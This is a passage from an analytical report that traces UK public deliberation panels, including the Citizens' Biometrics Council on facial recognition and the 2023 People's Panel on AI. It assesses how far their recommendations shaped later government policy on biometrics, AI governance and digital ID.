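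The Home Office followed in December 2025 with its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*. Ministers maintained that the police could already use facial recognition lawfully, but accepted that the rules were a patchwork. Residents of Croydon would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, national police guidance and several local documents to understand why cameras were scanning their high street. The Council's members had asked for legislation before large-scale use, whereas the government wanted it partly to give the police the confidence to use facial recognition at "significantly greater scale".

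Ten police forces in England and Wales had already used live facial recognition, and the Metropolitan Police attributed 962 arrests to it in the year to September 2025. Police nationally also ran more than 25,000 facial recognition searches a month on the Police National Database, comparing images from sources such as CCTV with photographs of people they had previously arrested. Two forces had a mobile app for checking someone's identity on the street. The campaign group Liberty reported that watchlists had included hundreds of children, some as young as 12.

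In a 2025 Home Office survey, 64% of respondents supported police use of facial recognition and 11% opposed it, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office. This is consistent with *Beyond Face Value*, because people can support a technology and still want limits on it. Only 24% of respondents considered live facial recognition always acceptable for finding criminals, while 64% considered it usually or sometimes acceptable.

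The government announced its plans on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises a law covering the police and other public bodies, and an independent oversight body that would take over and expand existing regulators' work. Creating a new body is closer to what the members wanted than the institute's suggestion of using an existing one. The new body could ask a court to ban a force from using a technology, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Police systems would need independent testing for bias, and the police and businesses would have separate statutory codes.

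The government is expanding the use of facial recognition before the law is in place. It has put £11 million into tripling the number of live facial recognition vans. A pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, and the Metropolitan Police reported a 10.5% fall in crime there from the previous year. The Home Office gave no figures for similar areas without cameras, so it is unclear how much of the fall the cameras caused.

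William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but said they lacked detail on how the new body would be funded, how the code for businesses would be enforced and how the law would define necessary and proportionate use. As of 17 November, the government had not yet put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament (*Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response*, 2026). On 25 November the Commons Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology that will include facial recognition (*New inquiry*, 2026).

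Police inspectors found that retrospective searches had problems the Council had worried about in 2020 (Bot Mutiny, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests*, 2026, summarising a Guardian report). The software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and some investigators did not know that a match was a lead rather than evidence. Police had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted. The Home Office says it has tested a replacement algorithm that is accurate and free of bias, which forces can introduce from 2027.

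### How far the recommendations got

| What members wanted | Position in early December 2026 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| A biometrics law covering all sectors | Law planned for police and other public bodies; statutory code planned for businesses | Partial, if Parliament passes it |
| One independent regulator that can license uses and punish misuse | New body planned, able to seek injunctions against police forces | Partial, if Parliament passes it |
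| No large-scale use before legislation | Police use already widespread and growing | None |
| Opt-in consent for commercial uses | ICO guidance usually requires explicit consent and a suitable alternative | Close |
| Removal of racial bias before use; minimum accuracy of 95% or more | Independent bias tests planned; bias remains in retrospective searches | Weak |
| Deletion of data that organisations no longer need | Police have kept some custody photographs they should have deleted | Weak in policing |

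Neither the ICO nor the Home Office is known to have responded formally to the Council. The ICO came closest by considering the recommendations while drafting its guidance and asking members whether its plans went far enough. Its acknowledgement is the best evidence that the Council contributed to any policy.

The evidence that the Council contributed to the planned law is weaker. In its consultation, the Home Office welcomed the Ryder Review and the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2025 report but did not mention the Council. The Council could have influenced the law indirectly through either document. The institute said that the members' recommendations would feed into the Ryder Review, although Peppin described the two projects as independent and parallel. In its 2026 response, the Home Office cited its own survey and a new public dialogue with under-represented groups.

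During the consultation, the plans moved closer to what the Council had recommended. The government first proposed a law covering only law enforcement, then added other public bodies and a code for businesses. Many others also had a chance to argue for wider rules, though, and there is no sign that the Council's report prompted the change. Adoption of the members' more distinctive ideas would be better evidence of their influence, but the measures the Home Office announced in November did not include licences, biometrics officers, prison sentences or a public role in drafting the law.

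## The People's Panel on AI at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and what followed

On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and representatives of more than 20 countries discussed advanced AI behind closed doors, according to the Kavli Centre for Ethics, Science, and the Public (KCESP). In the same week the AI Fringe, a separate programme of events in London and elsewhere, covered a wider range of subjects, including jobs, education and elections.

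Connected by Data objected that ordinary people had almost no part in any of this. The Fringe was meant to make up for the closed summit, but its organisers had mostly invited businesses and non-profits, according to Open Future's *AI and the Commons* (2024). Tennison and Davies of Connected by Data argued in *Let's give people power over AI* that when people treat AI's makers as the only ones who understand it, those makers get to set the terms for its use and regulation. Connected by Data responded with the People's Panel on AI, which it called a deliberative review, meaning a public panel that follows an event and gives a verdict on it. The panel is separate from the similarly named People's Panel for AI, in which Greater Manchester residents question businesses about their products.

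### Four days in London

The Sortition Foundation drew the panel's 12 members from its volunteers. They were aged 22 to 70 and came from across England. Some used AI at work or had planned holidays with ChatGPT, while others had never tried an AI tool. They met on Zoom for two hours the week before the summit, and 11 of them then spent four days in London. Hopkins Van Mil, which had also run the Citizens' Biometrics Council's discussions, facilitated the panel.

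The members went to selected Fringe sessions at the British Library and tried generative AI tools. At KCESP's travelling Hopes and Fears Lab, they talked to scientists about AI in health, work and the arts. They watched recordings of the summit's closing session and questioned four experts about who should govern AI. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) records that one of the four was an official from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The members wrote their recommendations on the Friday morning and presented them that afternoon.

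Most members arrived afraid of AI. Tennison and Davies thought that trying the tools had helped, because members discovered, for instance, that ChatGPT could not tell them the day's weather. AI began to seem less magical and more like something they could use. That reassurance depended partly on the limits of AI in 2023, and chatbots that search the web can now give the day's weather.

The Mozilla Foundation was the panel's main funder. The other two were the Ada Lovelace Institute, which paid for an independent evaluation, and KCESP, which also supplied some of the evidence. Both sat on the panel's advisory group with Milltown Partners. Milltown Partners organised the Fringe, so it was advising a panel that would judge its own event. There is no sign that it softened the verdict, since the members criticised both the Fringe and the summit.

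### The seven recommendations

The panel recommended:

1. A global governing body for AI that brings together citizens, impartial experts and governments, with the Global South taking part in regulation.
2. A system of governance in the UK with citizens at the heart of decisions. Roundtables of scientists, ethicists, companies and others would supply evidence and then work with government and citizens on decisions.
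3. Efforts to raise awareness of AI at school, at home, at work and in the community, covering risks such as addiction to social media as well as opportunities.
4. A safe transition to working alongside AI, with training so that nobody is left behind. Employers could pay into a fund for retraining.
5. A continued national conversation on AI, which would include keeping the People's Panel.
6. Inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI enhances and balances human needs.
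7. Transparency at all times from everyone with a stake in AI, for example through a "black box flight recorder" for AI models.

An aircraft's flight recorder stores data so that investigators can work out what caused a crash. The members wanted something similar for AI that would protect companies' intellectual property but could be shared openly when things went wrong. Connected by Data's chapter of the AI Fringe report described a tamper-proof record that investigators and inquiries could open when the public interest required it. This is narrower, because an investigator can read a record without publishing it. The proposal also doesn't specify what the recorder would store. A log of a model's inputs and outputs might show how it reached a bad decision, but not how it picked up the fault in training.

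The retraining fund would make employers help pay for the disruption AI causes to their workers. The members did not suggest a rate or say whether companies that replaced staff with AI should pay more. Even so, one person at the presentation praised it as "specific and tangible", which few of the other recommendations were.

The members wanted citizens to help make decisions, not just be consulted, both in Britain and in the global body. They compared this to jury service, in which the state already trusts ordinary people with life-changing decisions. But a criminal jury's verdict is binding, and the panel did not say what would happen if citizens and ministers disagreed about AI.

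### Red lines and gaps

The panel also discussed what should be off limits for AI: increasing inequality or division, supporting discriminatory profiling, abusing personal data, and replacing human contact where it is best for society. A fuller list in Davies, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6*, also includes taking over critical roles such as those of judges and jurors. Connected by Data wrote in the AI Fringe report that social media platforms already often risked crossing these lines.

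On the last morning the members reviewed what they had heard that week. They were glad that speakers had discussed jobs, education and elections, and that the Bletchley Declaration, the summit's agreed statement, acknowledged the importance of safety. They wanted to hear more about AI's effect on the climate, the power of the people who build it, the harm it was already doing through social media, and how citizens should be involved. They also wanted practical safeguards against AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction (Davies).

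The panel's members cared about everyday effects, but their request for safeguards shows that they also wanted governments to deal with extreme risks. This complicates a common view of what the public cares about, which appears in the AI Fringe report's chapter on industry. The chapter described existential risks as outside the public's sphere of influence and said that everyday effects did more to shape people's opinions.

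One of the panel's firmest views was that Britain needed binding laws with real consequences for companies that broke them. Members asked why the country was not following the European Union in developing such laws. "How are you going to regulate if you don't have repercussions?" asked one. The panel's seven recommendations mention governance and regulatory cooperation but do not call for binding law, so a minister could accept all seven and still leave AI companies to follow voluntary rules.

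### How much weight the verdict can bear

The panel had only 11 members, and according to Open Future, retired people were over-represented because they were the ones who could come to London at short notice. This matters because the panel's most concrete proposal concerned the workplace, although the members did include people of working age.

The panel's task was also much broader than the RSA's list of good practice recommends, since it had to judge AI as a whole and two events about it. It had one morning to write its recommendations. This probably explains why some of them, such as the call for inclusive collaboration, would be hard to oppose and hard for an official to act on. The government had not commissioned the panel and so had no obligation to consider its recommendations.

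Connected by Data replied to doubts about such panels by pointing to their speed and low cost. Henrietta Hopkins of Hopkins Van Mil had worried that six weeks was too little time to prepare for proper deliberation, but came to think that the pace had created momentum and helped members to trust each other. She began to use what she called "lightning deliberation" in other work. Connected by Data said that the panel had accounted for only a small share of the event's total cost and urged other organisers to budget for one. That comparison leaves out the Fringe's budget and set-up, which Open Future pointed out the panel had relied on. An organiser starting from nothing would have to pay for these.

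Connected by Data also said that the panel had changed how experts talked about AI. One person at the presentation found it humbling to hear members ask about jobs, schools and disabled neighbours, and realised how absorbed in detail the specialists had become. Davies told Open Future that policymakers and experts use different arguments when the public is in the room. The claim is plausible, but the evidence is mostly comments from people who chose to attend.

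Open Future found it hard to imagine that the recommendations of all such panels would have a direct political effect. It thought the panels were more useful for bringing the public, experts and people in power together, and for getting different views into the media. It had just launched a deliberative process of its own, so it had no obvious reason to play down what such panels could achieve.

### From the panel to a citizens' track

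Two members, Janet and Sharif, spoke in the opening session of techUK's Digital Ethics Summit in December 2023. Janet later spoke at a conference on AI in education at a school in Truro. The panel kept meeting monthly on Zoom. Connected by Data had not planned for these meetings and agreed to support them only until the end of March 2024 (Connected by Data's *People’s Panel on AI Bulletin 7*). This partly fulfilled the members' request to keep the panel, but it had no public money or official role.

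The panel also led to another commission. Public Voices in AI, a research programme that ran from April 2024 to March 2025, asked Connected by Data to convene a People's Advisory Panel. All six members had taken part in public discussions of AI before, and three were apparently from the 2023 panel. They commented on the programme's survey questions, the communities its research had missed, and how to present the results. According to Connected by Data's *Public Voices in AI*, DSIT officials attended one meeting in November 2024 to get the panel's views on early designs for the government's new digital centre.

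The advisory panel's effect on the research is fairly well documented. A researcher wrote in the University of Sheffield's *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people’s experiences and opinions* that the programme's evidence review had "benefited enormously" from the panel's input. DSIT has made no similar acknowledgement.

By 2026 Connected by Data was trying to get public panels into international meetings. In *Expanding the Visibility of Public Voice on AI*, Davies estimated that direct testimony from people affected by AI made up less than 1% of what delegates could have encountered at the India AI Impact Summit that February. A symposium on public participation in AI a few days earlier had included more than 90 presentations. Davies concluded that there was plenty of evidence about what the public wanted, but people in power could easily miss or ignore it.

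To address this, he proposed a "citizens' track" at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central to AI governance?* (2026) reports that more than 50 people joined a launch workshop in March, and takes the 2025 climate summit's citizens' track as a model. Davies and three co-authors then set out the plan in a white paper, *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*. They wanted the leaders of global AI talks to create "docking points" for hearing and considering the results of public deliberations from around the world. Funders would pay for local assemblies and for the staff and institutions to connect them to the talks.

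The UN Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. The Citizens' Track organised sessions on an associated day for campaigners, companies and others, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The track therefore ran alongside the talks but did not yet have a formal way to feed into them. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists "multistakeholder engagement" among the recurring themes, but not public deliberation. Multistakeholder engagement can mean little more than inviting organisations.

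### No standing assembly on AI

Britain had no permanent public body for deliberating on AI by early December 2026. In a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, 60% of UK adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* cites that figure to argue for a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society, with proper resources and a continuing role in decisions. The proposal came from a one-day event in March 2026 with 99 people from government, the NHS, finance, universities, civil society and the wider public. Most of them were not randomly chosen citizens of the kind who would sit in the assembly.

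People who feel left out of decisions do not necessarily campaign for a citizens' assembly. A petition for an urgent assembly on AI, which would have required the government to enact its recommendations, closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures (Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*). Other campaigners have started an assembly, the House of the People, without waiting for the government. It aims to be a permanent citizens' assembly on the country's big problems, and scheduled its second sitting for February 2026. It fills its seats by a weighted lottery among applicants and has no official power.

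In 2026 the Cabinet Office convened a large public panel on digital identity, the second stage of a consultation on a voluntary national digital ID that opened in March. The Sortition Foundation recruited the members by civic lottery, a more open method than the opt-in list it had used in 2023. The polling company Ipsos ran seven workshops, online and in Birmingham, and an oversight group including MPs, peers and civil liberties experts advised on the design. In *Proof of Identity*, the minister Frith (2026) put the planned cost at about £630,000. Frith later confirmed that the panel had 120 members, which makes the planned cost about £5,250 each. The final cost was £800,000, according to internal figures in PoliticsHome's *Government Spent £15m On Digital ID Before Policy Was Scrapped* (2026).

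This panel had much of what the People's Panel on AI lacked, including a government commission, a specific policy to discuss and a promise of a formal response. The UK government's *Making public services work for you with your digital identity* committed ministers to publishing that response after the consultation. The panel finished on 21 June. About a month later the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, scrapped digital ID. There is no known published response to the panel's recommendations.

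Burnham's decision cannot be credited to the panel, because he had criticised the scheme within days of its announcement in September 2025. Dunlop and Rutter wrote in *Andy Burnham’s ID card surprise is very unsurprising* that the people consulted might now feel their time had been "rather wasted". They thought the government should have addressed the public's concerns from the start instead of adding consultation at the end. Ministers had already made their biggest concession in January, when they dropped plans to make the ID mandatory. PoliticsHome reported that people inside government had hoped the panel would win back public support, the kind of use Hintz and colleagues warned about.

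### Response, match and contribution

The government is not known to have responded formally to the People's Panel on AI, although a DSIT official talked to the members before they wrote their recommendations. When Connected by Data reviewed the project with members and advisers in March 2024, the challenges it listed still included getting policymakers to take the recommendations seriously.

Later policy has addressed some of the subjects the panel raised, but it matches the panel's proposals less closely. In the foreword to the AI Fringe report, the editors welcomed the attention to skills and training in the government's response to its consultation on AI regulation. But almost everyone at the Fringe favoured training, and the panel's idea was distinctive because it called for employers to pay into a fund for it. The UN Dialogue brings most of the world's governments together to talk about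 AI, as the panel wanted, but it is not a governing body and citizens have no share in its decisions.

On 30 November 2026, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and called for an international agreement on four principles (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Under one of them, developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly. This is close to the panel's call for transparency, but an incident report alone does not give investigators a record to check against the company's account. The announcement did not include a citizens' body, and Burnham said that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future. The panel had wanted citizens to work on those decisions alongside the government.

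There is no evidence that the panel contributed to any of these policies. Its clearest effects were on the people involved. Hopkins changed how she worked, some members kept speaking in public, and Connected by Data went on to build the advisory panel and the citizens' track. The November 2024 meeting with DSIT officials is the most promising place to look for an effect on government, because the officials brought designs they could still change.
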